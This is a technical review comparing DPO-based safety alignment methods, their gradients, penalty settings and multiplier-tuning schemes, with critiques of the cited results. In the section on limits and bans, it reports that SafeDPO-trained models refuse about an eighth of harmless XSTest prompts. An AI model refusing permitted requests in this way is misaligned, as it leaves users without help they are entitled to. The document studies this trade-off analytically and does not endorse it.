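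The Bounded-DPO paper argues that DPO and DPO-Positive are unstable because the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The gradient does grow this way, but the argument is misleading about training because the model's parameters receive that gradient multiplied by the probability itself, which cancels the growth. DPO's push on the log-probability never exceeds beta. Bounded-DPO may be too weak for some safety work, because its push on the rejected response fades once that response is several times less likely than under the reference model, and a developer may want a far larger reduction for dangerous instructions.

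### Suan: a bounded pull on both responses

Cherednichenko and Klypa design the gradient directly instead of deriving it from RLHF. One part of their loss compares the two responses without a reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_P=-\log\sigma\left(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+\tau\right).$$

They set $\tau$ to 1 and call it a margin, but its sign is the opposite of SafeDPO's safety margin, so it lowers the gradient weight and lets the policy stop sooner. The loss also has no beta to shrink the log-probabilities, so the weight acts almost like a switch. In the first worked example, the weight starts at 0.73 because the policy favours the rejected response. After update A it is about 0.00002, while DPO's weight would still be 0.23.

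The second part pulls both responses towards the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_P+\beta\mathcal{L}_R$, so beta here sets the strength of a separate term. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}_R$ multiplies that of each log-probability by

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)-\frac{1}{2}.$$

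This factor is zero when the policy agrees with the reference model and always stays between -0.5 and 0.5. A common alternative, half the squared log-ratio, has a factor equal to the log-ratio. The rejected response in update B has lost 17 in log-probability, so the squared version would pull with a strength of 17, compared with 0.5 for Suan. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose the bounded form so that the pull could not overwhelm the preference term.

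The pull also applies to the rejected response, so it tends to restore an unsafe response that training has suppressed. If the two log-probabilities in the worked example could move freely and beta were 0.1, the two parts of the loss would balance when the chosen response's log-probability had risen by about 2.1 and the rejected response's had fallen by the same amount. The unsafe response would still be about an eighth as likely as it was before. DPO has no balance point for this pair.

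A real model shares parameters across prompts, so many pairs pushing the same way can change its behaviour far more than this one-pair calculation implies. Cherednichenko and Klypa in fact report attack success rates close to DPO's. Still, the calculation shows that Suan's loss is not designed to drive the probability of an unsafe response towards zero.

The published $\mathcal{L}_P$ is also sensitive to response length because it compares the total log-probabilities of the two responses, and a short refusal nearly always has a higher total than a page of harmful instructions. Such a pair starts with a weight near zero even if the model is likely to start writing the instructions. DPO avoids this problem at the start of training because it measures each response against the reference model.

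### B-DPO: unequal pushes on the two responses

Balanced DPO (B-DPO), which is unrelated to Bounded-DPO, changes how strongly DPO pushes the preferred response up relative to how strongly it pushes the rejected one down. Zhao, Wang and colleagues start from their finding that a model may comprehend one response in a pair better than the other. They measure comprehension by an estimate of mutual information, $I(x,y)$, which is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt minus its average uncertainty with the prompt. A large difference means that the prompt makes the response much easier for the model to predict.

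To test whether imbalance does harm, they split 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in half by their difference in mutual information and trained a model on each half with DPO. The large-difference half produced higher reward margins but a less safe model. For Mistral 7B, the safety gap was 1.28 points on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 4 points on XSTest. Pairs with large differences may also differ in length or style, so the experiment doesn't establish that comprehension caused the gap.

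B-DPO gives each implicit reward a weight inside the sigmoid:

$$\lambda_w=\frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{a}}{I(x,y_w)^{a}+I(x,y_l)^{a}},\qquad \lambda_l=\frac{2\,I(x,y_w)^{a}}{I(x,y_w)^{a}+I(x,y_l)^{a}}.$$

The weights add up to 2, and the better-understood response gets the smaller one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues set the exponent $a$ to 1.5. They then multiply the loss by a scaling factor, which training treats as a constant, to restore DPO's usual gradient weight. The resulting gradient is simple:

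$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{B-DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left(\lambda_w\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda_l\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right).$$

On unsafe prompts, the models' comprehension, as measured by mutual information, tended to be better for the safe response. If the safe response's mutual information is twice that of the unsafe one, $\lambda_w$ is 0.52 and $\lambda_l$ is 1.48. B-DPO then pushes the safe response up about half as strongly as DPO does and pushes the unsafe one down about 1.5 times as strongly. This is the reverse of what DPO-Positive does. Lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves DPO's margin unchanged but increases B-DPO's weighted margin. B-DPO could therefore make likelihood displacement worse on the pairs that matter most for safety.

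The reported results are still good. The table shows the percentage of safe responses for three models of about 7 billion parameters, each trained for one epoch. The GCG attacks were again transferred from elsewhere.

| | StrongReject: DPO | StrongReject: SafeDPO | StrongReject: B-DPO | GCG: DPO | GCG: SafeDPO | GCG: B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 90.9 | 98.6 |
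| Mistral | 70.3 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 65.3 | 46.7 | 81.8 |
| Vicuna | 78.9 | 80.5 | 85.6 | 90.5 | 79.2 | 90.9 |

B-DPO also did best against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request, but its two-point lead over the next-best method is just one of the 50 test cases. B-DPO's scores on general benchmarks stayed close to DPO's. For example, the Qwen2 model solved 72.7% of grade-school mathematics problems with B-DPO and 72.3% with DPO.

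The size of the gain is uncertain. Zhao, Wang and colleagues chose $a$ by its StrongReject score on Qwen2, the same benchmark and model on which they report B-DPO's largest advantage. They report no repeated runs. In their ablation, the weights alone raised the StrongReject score from 84.0 to 85.3, and the scaling factor alone raised it to 86.6. The factor is meant to correct a side effect of the weights, yet it produced a larger gain without them than they did alone. This suggests that part of the improvement comes from random variation or from how the factor redistributes emphasis among pairs. They used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, so none of their tests would show whether B-DPO makes a model refuse harmless requests more often.

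### The terms side by side

The gradient column gives the factor that multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability, excluding any overall coefficient on a separate push-down term. A bounded factor can still cause damage if it never shrinks towards zero, as happens with plain minimisation.

| Term | Acts on | Data needed | Gradient factor | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood minimisation | Unsafe response | Unsafe responses | Bounded, constant at 1; never fades | Unlearning |
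| Unlikelihood loss | Single tokens | Tokens marked as unwanted | Unbounded for near-certain tokens; fades for improbable ones | Less repetitive text |
| NPO | Unsafe response | Unsafe responses | Bounded by 2; fades as the response falls | Unlearning without collapse |
| DOOR | Safe response up, unsafe response down | Safe and unsafe responses to harmful prompts, plus harmless examples | Bounded: 1 for the safe response, NPO's factor for the unsafe one | Resistance to jailbreaks |
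| DPO-Positive | Chosen response, when below its reference probability | Preference pairs with safe winners | Bounded by $\beta(1+\lambda)$; fades as the penalised margin grows | Preventing a fall in the chosen response |
| Added log-likelihood | Chosen response | Chosen responses fit to imitate | Bounded, constant at $\alpha$ | Keeping format and chosen probability |
| Suan's pull | Both responses, towards the reference model | Preference pairs | Bounded by $\beta/2$; fades near the reference model | Limiting drift without dominating training |
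| B-DPO | Both responses, unequally | Preference pairs and mutual information | Bounded by $2\beta$; fades as the margin grows | Less overfitting to one response |

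## Setting the strength of the penalty

Each of these safety terms has at least one coefficient that a developer must choose. The simplest method is to fix a value by hand. In a sweep, the developer trains a model at each of several values and compares the results. The developer can also set a limit on harm and let an algorithm find the penalty that meets it, though this usually requires extra models or many more training runs.

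### Fixing a value by hand

The bound on $C$ that Kim and colleagues proved seems to offer a way to choose it. If beta is 0.1 and the reference model gives safe responses half of its probability, $C$ has to exceed the range of the helpfulness reward by only 0.46 to keep the optimal policy's probability of an unsafe response below 1%. The choice therefore depends mainly on that range. DPO has no reward model to measure it with, but the Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate. A response whose reward is 7 higher than another's wins 99.9% of comparisons, and few comparisons between two sensible answers are that one-sided. A $C$ of about 10 should therefore be more than enough in theory.

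Kim and colleagues use a safety margin of 10, and Nguyen and colleagues use a $C$ of 30. Both groups first swap the mixed pairs, which makes the target infinite. The constants therefore only affect how hard and how long training pushes towards that target, which the bound cannot determine.

A value chosen by hand can still work for more than one model. Kim and colleagues trained five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using a margin of 10 and the same preference data, beta and other settings for each. The harmless ratio, the share of test responses that an automatic cost model scores as harmless, stayed between 95.5% and 97.9%. The margin might need to change with different preference data or a different beta.

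### What the sweeps found

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight values of $C$ between 5 and 50 on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. At low values the model stayed helpful but became only slightly safer. A value of 30 gave the best balance, and from 40 upwards the results got worse because the model became more cautious but no more harmless. With $C$ fixed at 30, they also varied BSO's amplification parameter, which determines how steeply a mixed pair's weight grows. A value of 0.2 was best, 0.3 and 0.5 were somewhat worse, and both safety and helpfulness collapsed at 0.6 and above.

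These two limits may be the same. With amplification $a$, a mixed pair starts with a weight of about $e^{C(1+a)}/4$, which is $e^{48}/4$, or roughly $10^{20}$, both at $C=40$ with $a=0.2$ and at $C=30$ with $a=0.6$. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to the safety signal overwhelming the helpfulness signal. If their code follows the published formula, numerical overflow is another possible cause, because capping a gradient involves squaring it, and the square of $10^{20}$ is too large for 32-bit arithmetic.

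They varied each parameter only at the best value of the other, so they may have missed a better combination. A run took about 20 minutes on one GPU, so all 48 combinations would have taken 16 hours. They report no repeated runs and mention no separate data for choosing the settings, so the best setting's lead over SafeDPO is less certain.

SafeDPO was much less sensitive to the size of its margin. Kim and colleagues tried margins of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the harmless ratio was high at all of them. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful. They recommend margins up to about 10.

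SafeDPO also adds the margin to three ordinary DPO variants, which shows how much the margin achieves without SafeDPO's data rule. The table gives harmless ratios in per cent. On the helpfulness scale, the supervised model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness labels without a margin scores 10.

| Winner of each pair | Margin 0 | Margin 2 | Margin 5 | Margin 10 | Helpfulness at margins 0 and 10 |
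|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful response | 38.6 | 43.8 | 49.5 | 51.6 | 10.0, 9.2 |
| More helpful response, pairs with unsafe winners removed | 50.5 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 9.0, 8.8 |
| Safer response | 76.8 | 86.3 | 90.1 | 93.9 | 1.0, 3.4 |

A margin of 10 raised the harmless ratio by 12 to 17 points. Changing the labels from "more helpful" to "safer" raised it by 38 points without a margin. The margin helped most in the last row, where the labels already favour the safe response in mixed pairs. It can strengthen a correct label, but when the unsafe response is labelled the winner, it only removes the pair's influence on training.

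SafeDPO with the same margin scored 97.2% on safety and 4.9 on helpfulness. It beat the method in the last row slightly on safety and by more on helpfulness, probably because SafeDPO still ranks two safe responses by how helpful they are. A developer should therefore apply the data rule first, train once with no margin, and add one only if the model still gives too many unsafe responses.

### Why a large margin destabilises training

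A safety margin $\Delta$ gives a mixed pair a gradient weight of $\sigma(\Delta-m)$, where $m$ is the reward margin. Dividing $m$ by beta gives the log-ratio gap, which is how much the safe response's log-probability has increased relative to the unsafe one's since training began. The next table uses Kim and colleagues' beta of 0.1.

| Margin | Weight at the start | Weight at a gap of 50 | Gap at which the weight is 0.5 |
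|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 100 |
| 20 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 | 200 |
| 50 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 | 500 |

Raising the margin from 5 to 10 mainly makes the push last longer. It hardly changes the starting weight, which cannot exceed 1. This fits the previous table, where a margin of 5 already achieved about four-fifths of each gain in harmlessness.

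Let $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ again be the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, here the safe and the unsafe one. While the weight is close to 1, the gradient for the pair is approximately

$$-\beta\left(\nabla_\theta\ell_w-\nabla_\theta\ell_l\right).$$

The second term directly minimises the likelihood of the unsafe response, the method that produced gibberish in the unlearning experiments. Kim and colleagues compare it to an unlikelihood update, but the unlikelihood loss pushes a token down less as it becomes improbable, while the push from this term doesn't weaken. The first term is ordinary supervised training on the safe response. It may delay the damage but, as in plain DPO, it doesn't stop the log-probabilities of both responses from falling together.

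Suppose an unsafe response has 100 tokens and the whole gap comes from a fall in its log-probability. At a gap of 100, each token would be 2.7 times less likely on average. With a margin of 50, the weight is still one half at a gap of 500, where each token would be about 150 times less likely on average. Most of those tokens are ordinary words that the model also uses in harmless answers.

The weight reaches one half at a gap of $\Delta/\beta$, so halving beta doubles that gap. A margin from a published sweep is therefore a reasonable starting point only at the same beta. Nguyen and colleagues list no beta among their settings, and their weights have no upper limit, so their $C$ of 30 cannot be converted into a SafeDPO margin. Unlike SafeDPO's margin, ADPO's toxic margin lowers the starting weight, so a larger coefficient can weaken the penalty's effect.

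### Letting a limit set the penalty

A developer may find it easier to say how much harm is acceptable than to choose a penalty. Safe RLHF starts from such a limit. Let $c(x,y)$ be the cost of a response, a measure of its harm, and let $d$ be the highest acceptable average cost. The policy should maximise the usual RLHF objective subject to $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\leq d$. The standard approach is to move the limit into the objective:

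$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\lambda\left(c(x,y)-d\right)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The coefficient $\lambda\geq 0$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a price per unit of cost. If the cost is a yes-or-no safety label, $\lambda$ is the same as the penalty $C$. The difference is that an algorithm now adjusts it. After finding the best policy $\pi_\lambda$ for the current price, the algorithm measures that policy's average cost and updates

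$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}[c(x,y)]-d\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when there is room to spare.

In the earlier example of the neighbour's house, with beta at 1 and a limit of 10% on unsafe responses, the optimal policy gives the unsafe response 78% of the time when $\lambda$ is 0. With a step size of 2, the first update raises $\lambda$ to 1.37, which lowers the unsafe share to 48%. The second raises $\lambda$ to 2.13 and lowers the share to 30%. $\lambda$ settles at 3.49, where the share is exactly 10%.

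This works if at least one policy stays strictly within the limit (Slater's condition). A model that refuses everything usually does. Some multiplier then gives the penalised problem the same solution as the constrained one. However, the proof assumes the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, and a trained network can only approximate the optimal one.

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the policy by reinforcement learning and updating $\lambda$. Applying this idea to DPO raises a new difficulty because annotators compared responses for helpfulness or for harm, not by $r-\lambda c$, and the right $\lambda$ is unknown when the data are collected.

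### Relabelling the pairs for each multiplier

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) uses existing reward and cost models to produce the missing comparisons. Its method, Constrained DPO, scores both responses in every pair once for reward $r$ and cost $c$. For each $\lambda$, it marks the response with the higher $r-\lambda c$ as chosen and trains a policy with DPO. It then samples four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, measures their average cost and updates $\lambda$. With a cost limit of zero, $\lambda$ started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4 within 15 iterations. The procedure keeps the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit.

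In effect, this is a sweep in which the result of each DPO run determines the next value of $\lambda$. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) also point out in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that the published update lacks the floor at zero. A negative $\lambda$ would reward harm, although this was not a problem in a run that settled at 0.4.

Liu and colleagues' equivalence proof assumes that preference labels are drawn at random from a Bradley–Terry model, but to save computation, their code always labels the response with the higher score as preferred. The multiplier $\lambda$ then affects a label only if it reverses the order of the two responses. If one response is better by 3 in reward and worse by 6 in cost, the order reverses at a $\lambda$ of 0.5, and any further increase has no effect on that pair. Deterministic labels also bring back the infinite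 targets that affect SafeDPO.

Liu and colleagues compared their models with Beaver-v1, a model trained with Safe RLHF. At a $\lambda$ of 1, Constrained DPO had an average reward of 2.90 and an average cost of −9.47, compared with 0.39 and −11.64 for Beaver-v1. Plain DPO had a reward of 6.16 and a cost of 12.45. The reward and cost models that produced these scores had also labelled the training pairs, which may favour Constrained DPO. Beaver-v1 also started from a different base model.

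### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues avoid the repeated runs. They show that the best achievable value of the penalised objective at a given $\lambda$, called the dual function, has an explicit formula:

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\left(c(x,y)-d\right)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The inner average is over responses from the reference model, which is frozen, so one set of scored samples can be used for every $\lambda$. The function is convex, so a simple numerical search can find the $\lambda$ that minimises it, which is the right multiplier. The method then needs only one training run, at that multiplier. In the neighbour's-house example, the search gives 3.49 without training any policy. Huang and colleagues demonstrated the search with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They set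 the limit as a minimum improvement in safety over the reference model instead of an absolute threshold.

The method has two versions. MoCAN gets its scores from a reward model and a safety model. PeCAN works from preference data and gets its scores from additional language models trained for helpfulness and safety.

The formula is exact, but estimating it from samples can be difficult when beta is small. When beta is 0.1, a response whose penalised reward is 1 higher than another's counts about 22,000 times as much in the inner average. One or two of the 128 samples may then determine the result for a prompt, and good responses that the reference model rarely generates may not appear among the samples.

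The final training run can also fail to produce the policy that the calculation assumes. Kim and colleagues trained both versions at several fixed multipliers, using the public code. Raising MoCAN's multiplier from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the harmless ratio only from 40.5% to 49.8%. Raising PeCAN's from 0.15 to 3.2 increased it from 48.4% to 90.6%, but helpfulness fell from 5.35 to 0.61. Kim and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, and they did not test the search for the multiplier. Still, MoCAN's small improvement suggests that even a correctly calculated multiplier may not make the model as safe as intended.

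### Training for helpfulness first, then safety

Another way to avoid comparisons based on $r-\lambda c$ is to split the training into two stages. The optimal policy for the penalised objective is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The first two factors are the optimal policy for helpfulness alone, up to normalisation. Call it $\pi_r$. The last factor then describes a second RLHF problem, with $\pi_r$ as the reference model, $-c$ as the reward and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of beta. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, turn this into a method named SACPO. It first trains the model with DPO on helpfulness preferences, then runs DPO again on safety preferences:

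$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_u\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $y_s$ is the safer response and $y_u$ the more harmful one. SACPO needs neither a reward model nor a cost model, and the two stages can use different prompts.

The formula doesn't determine $\lambda$, so it has to be chosen separately. With $\beta$ at 0.1, Wachi and colleagues trained models at values of $\beta/\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.01, which correspond to $\lambda$ from 1 to 10. They decided against updating $\lambda$ during training because evaluations of a language model are noisy and each update would require more training. In P-SACPO, a variant that needs less computation, they averaged the weights of the helpfulness-trained model and the most heavily penalised one in different proportions. This gives a range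 of trade-offs between helpfulness and safety after only two training runs.

The order of the stages should not matter in theory, but it sometimes did in practice, most visibly when safety came first and $\beta/\lambda$ was 0.01. Since $\beta/\lambda$ also scales the gradient, as $\beta$ does in plain DPO, a short safety stage could make a larger penalty look weaker than it is.

Wachi and colleagues prove bounds on how far the resulting policy can fall short in reward and safety. The bounds grow exponentially with the errors in the estimated reward, safety and multiplier, divided by beta. At a beta of 0.1, a combined error of 0.5 makes the exponential factor about 22,000, so the bounds guarantee little in practice unless the multiplier is almost right.

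In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) add a rule for updating the multiplier. Their method, primal-dual DPO, also begins by training a helpfulness policy. They present the second loss as distinct from SACPO's and derive it differently, by expressing the cost in terms of the two policies and fitting it to comparisons of harm. However, the original reference model cancels out of their formula, so for a given $\lambda$ their loss is exactly the SACPO loss above.

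The method uses a new way to estimate the average cost without a cost model. It takes safety labels for responses from the reference model and weights each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference model. This reuses existing labels, but the weights for whole responses can vary enormously. A response whose log-probability has risen by 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one whose probability has not changed. Responses that the reference model rarely gives are also missing from the estimate.

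Wei and colleagues prove that both the loss in reward and the violation of the limit shrink with more updates and more data, provided the data cover the relevant responses. This guarantee is fuller than those for the other methods because it covers errors from the first stage through to the final policy. But the bound includes the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible responses, so it is far too loose to give a useful figure for a language model. It also applies to an equal mixture of all the policies produced during training, whereas a developer would normally deploy only one.

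Their experiments used a simpler procedure than the full algorithm. They trained models with fixed multipliers of 1, 2, 3 and 4, then trained the model with a multiplier of 2 further, using an adaptive multiplier and 1,024 labelled responses. They report that less than an hour of this extra training improved on the fixed-multiplier models.

| Method | How the multiplier is set | Models needed besides the policy and original reference | Training of the policy | What the theory covers |
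|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Updated during training | Reward and cost models | One reinforcement learning run | No bound for the trained policy |
| Constrained DPO | Updated after each DPO run | Reward and cost models | One DPO run per multiplier | A correct multiplier exists; no bound for the trained policy |
| MoCAN | Calculated before training | Reward and safety models | One run | The search finds the right multiplier if the scores are correct |
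| PeCAN | Calculated before training | Language models trained for helpfulness and safety | One run | As for MoCAN |
| SACPO | Swept, or replaced by weight averaging | Helpfulness-trained policy | One helpfulness run, then one safety run per multiplier | Bounds that depend on the error in the multiplier |
| Primal-dual DPO | Updated between safety runs | Helpfulness-trained policy | One helpfulness run, then one safety run per multiplier | Bounds on reward and violation for a mixture of policies |

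### A limit on the average or a ban

All six methods limit the average cost, so a model can meet the limit and still be unsafe on particular prompts. Suppose half the prompts resemble the neighbour's-house example, and on the other half the unsafe response has a helpfulness reward of 6 instead of 2. If the limit is again 10% unsafe responses on average, the multiplier settles at about 6.7. The model then responds unsafely 0.4% of the time on the first kind of prompt and almost 20% of the time on the second, so the remaining harm is concentrated on the prompts where unsafe help is most useful to the person asking.

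The scale of the cost can weaken the limit further. Many cost models give safe responses negative scores, so a very safe answer can offset a dangerous one. The Constrained DPO model at a $\lambda$ of 0.4 met its limit of zero with an average cost of −0.58, but its costs had a spread of about 17. If the costs were distributed symmetrically, nearly half of its responses would have counted as unsafe. In one published sample, the model answered a request for help with smuggling by describing how to choose a route and hide the goods. Using yes-or-no labels as the cost avoids this problem because the limit then applies to the share of unsafe responses.

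With such labels, a limit of zero bans every unsafe response. No policy can go below that limit, so Slater's condition fails and the multiplier keeps rising instead of settling. SafeDPO handles this case by assuming an infinite penalty from the start and building it into the data rule.

Banning unsafe responses appears to increase refusals of harmless prompts. On the unsafe prompts of XSTest, Kim and colleagues found that all of SafeDPO's responses were harmless, compared with 86% for SACPO and 84.5% for both Safe RLHF and P-SACPO. On the harmless prompts, SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the time, while the other three did so between 1.2% and 3.2% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the hard constraint. But an infinite penalty does not change the balance between safe help and refusal in the optimal policy, so the extra refusals must come from the labels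 or from how training generalises to similar prompts. The margin of 10 may have contributed, but they report no XSTest results for smaller margins. A sweep of the margin should therefore measure refusals on harmless prompts at every value, including zero.

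## Testing the claim that a penalty stabilises training

The claim that a safety penalty stabilises DPO rests largely on Kim and Lee's ADPO paper, but neither the paper's argument about ambiguous labels nor its training curves are conclusive. Research on how DPO fails is more useful because it shows what a stabilising term would have to prevent.

### The argument from ambiguous labels

In preference data, the label "chosen" can reflect several values at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. Kim and Lee argue that a model trained on such labels learns to give replies that do moderately well on every criterion. For example, "I don't understand the question" is rarely the best or the worst reply to a hostile user.

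DPO's loss gives this argument some support. Suppose two kinds of reply each win half their comparisons because the labels follow different criteria on different prompts. A reward margin of 2 in favour of one kind gives a loss of 0.13 when that kind wins and 2.13 when it loses, or 1.13 on average. A margin of zero gives a lower loss, 0.69, so training discourages the model from favouring either kind. A toxic reply loses every comparison, so its labels never conflict, and this is the clear criterion Kim and Lee have in mind.

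A margin of zero does not by itself explain evasiveness, though. It keeps two kinds of reply at their original odds, but does not make a third, evasive kind more likely. Evasive replies become more likely only if they gain probability that the other replies lose. Kim and Lee's DPO models did become more evasive than their ADPO model, but that result could have several causes. Kim and Lee had also discarded pairs with no clear winner, which should have removed some of the ambiguity before training. ADPO keeps any ambiguous pairs that remained.

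### What the curves measure

During training, Kim and Lee tracked the "chosen KL", which compares the policy with the reference model on chosen replies, and the "toxic KL", which compares the policy with the toxic model on toxic replies. At the best checkpoints, the chosen KL was −2.0 for DPO and 0.06 for ADPO. It dropped rapidly under DPO, which Kim and Lee interpret as sensitivity to beta, and declined steadily under ADPO.

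A KL divergence cannot be negative, so −2.0 must be something else. Instead of averaging the log-ratio over the policy's own replies, Kim and Lee averaged it over a fixed set of chosen replies, which yields

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}.$$

This number is useful because it shows whether chosen replies have become more or less likely. If it sums over the tokens of each reply, a value of −2.0 means that a chosen reply was typically about one-seventh as likely as before training, and 0.06 means almost no change. But it is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved overall, because a policy could change drastically on other replies and still score zero.

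Some decline is also normal. Averaged over replies sampled from the reference model at temperature 1, the log-ratio equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative as soon as the policy changes. Kim and Lee's chosen replies came from the fine-tuned model, but they were the better reply in each pair, and some were sampled at a higher temperature. A modest negative value therefore does not by itself indicate instability. Kim and Lee give −2 to 1 as the range of their best models, so DPO's result is at the edge of that range.

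The curves also show ADPO's chosen replies losing probability during training, though more slowly. Kim and Lee note that the chosen and toxic curves followed similar trends. A penalty that worked as intended would ideally separate them.

The two runs differed in more than the penalty:

| | DPO | ADPO |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Gamma | none | 0.2 |
| Best epoch, out of five | 2 | 4 |
| Average log-ratio of chosen replies | −2.0 | 0.06 |
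| Runs | 1 | 1 |

The difference in beta matters most. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that beta sets how sharply the loss distinguishes a chosen response from a rejected one, as well as being the coefficient of the KL penalty. At a beta of 0.9, a pair's gradient weight falls to 0.1 once the log-probability gap between the two responses has grown by 2.4, whereas at 0.3 the gap has to grow by 7.3. With plain gradient descent, a larger beta also makes the first steps larger. One would therefore expect a beta of 0.9 to produce a quick early change, with or without a toxic response.

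The starting models may also have differed. Kim and Lee trained DPO from both an ordinary fine-tuned model and the one whose training data included toxic dialogues, and they do not say which run the curves show. *Stable Preference Optimization* notes that earlier work found DPO to depend strongly on its supervised starting model, so the choice of starting model could matter as much as the loss.

Kim and Lee conclude that ADPO is more stable "across a range of hyperparameters", but their paper contains no sweep that would support this. It reports one best setting per method, and its evidence for stability is limited to the smoothness of two curves. A rapid drop at a single beta cannot show how the result changes with beta.

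Even a chosen log-ratio near zero would not prove that a model is healthy. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two similar methods. Neither a higher probability for preferred responses nor a larger gap between preferred and dispreferred ones reliably improved the models' answers. Slightly lower probabilities tended to go with more varied output and better performance on new prompts. Whether a fall in probability is harmful depends on how large it is and which responses gain the lost probability.

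### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the probability of chosen responses. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

They produced the catastrophic kind in a very simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer in one token whether it agreed. They first trained each model on the preferred tokens with supervised learning, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens whose probability rose most.

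The cause is in the model's last layer, which has a vector for every token. A token's score is the inner product of its vector with the model's internal state. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves that state along the difference between the two vectors, and the subtraction cancels whatever the words have in common, including most of what makes them negative. The example below uses invented vectors with two components, one for negation and one for plainness, and keeps the vectors fixed while the state moves.

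| Token | Vector | Change in score per unit of movement | Probability at start | After 1 unit | After 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | +1 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Never | (2.5, −1) | −3.25 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, 2), which is mostly plainness with a little affirmation. "Yes" fits that direction better than "No" does, but the log-odds of "No" over "Never" still rise by 4.25 with each unit, so the DPO loss keeps falling.

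For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. To compute it, they sum the model's hidden states over each response in a pair, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. They then trained models on 512-pair groups with different CHES scores. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and this ordering held exactly for every model on the main dataset. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict how much the probability fell.

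The most relevant experiment in "Unintentional Unalignment" used DPO to train two chat models, both already moderately safe, purely to refuse unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between the responses when both or neither were refusals. Both were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After training, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 80.5% to 54.8%. These figures are for the training prompts, and the rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no helpfulness objective, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the result.

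Refusal rates fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates. Adding a log-likelihood term on the chosen response also raised them, but by less.

This suggests a weakness in SafeDPO, because its data rule keeps pairs of two safe responses, which can include two nearly identical refusals, and its safety margin has no effect on these pairs.

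### The squeezing effect

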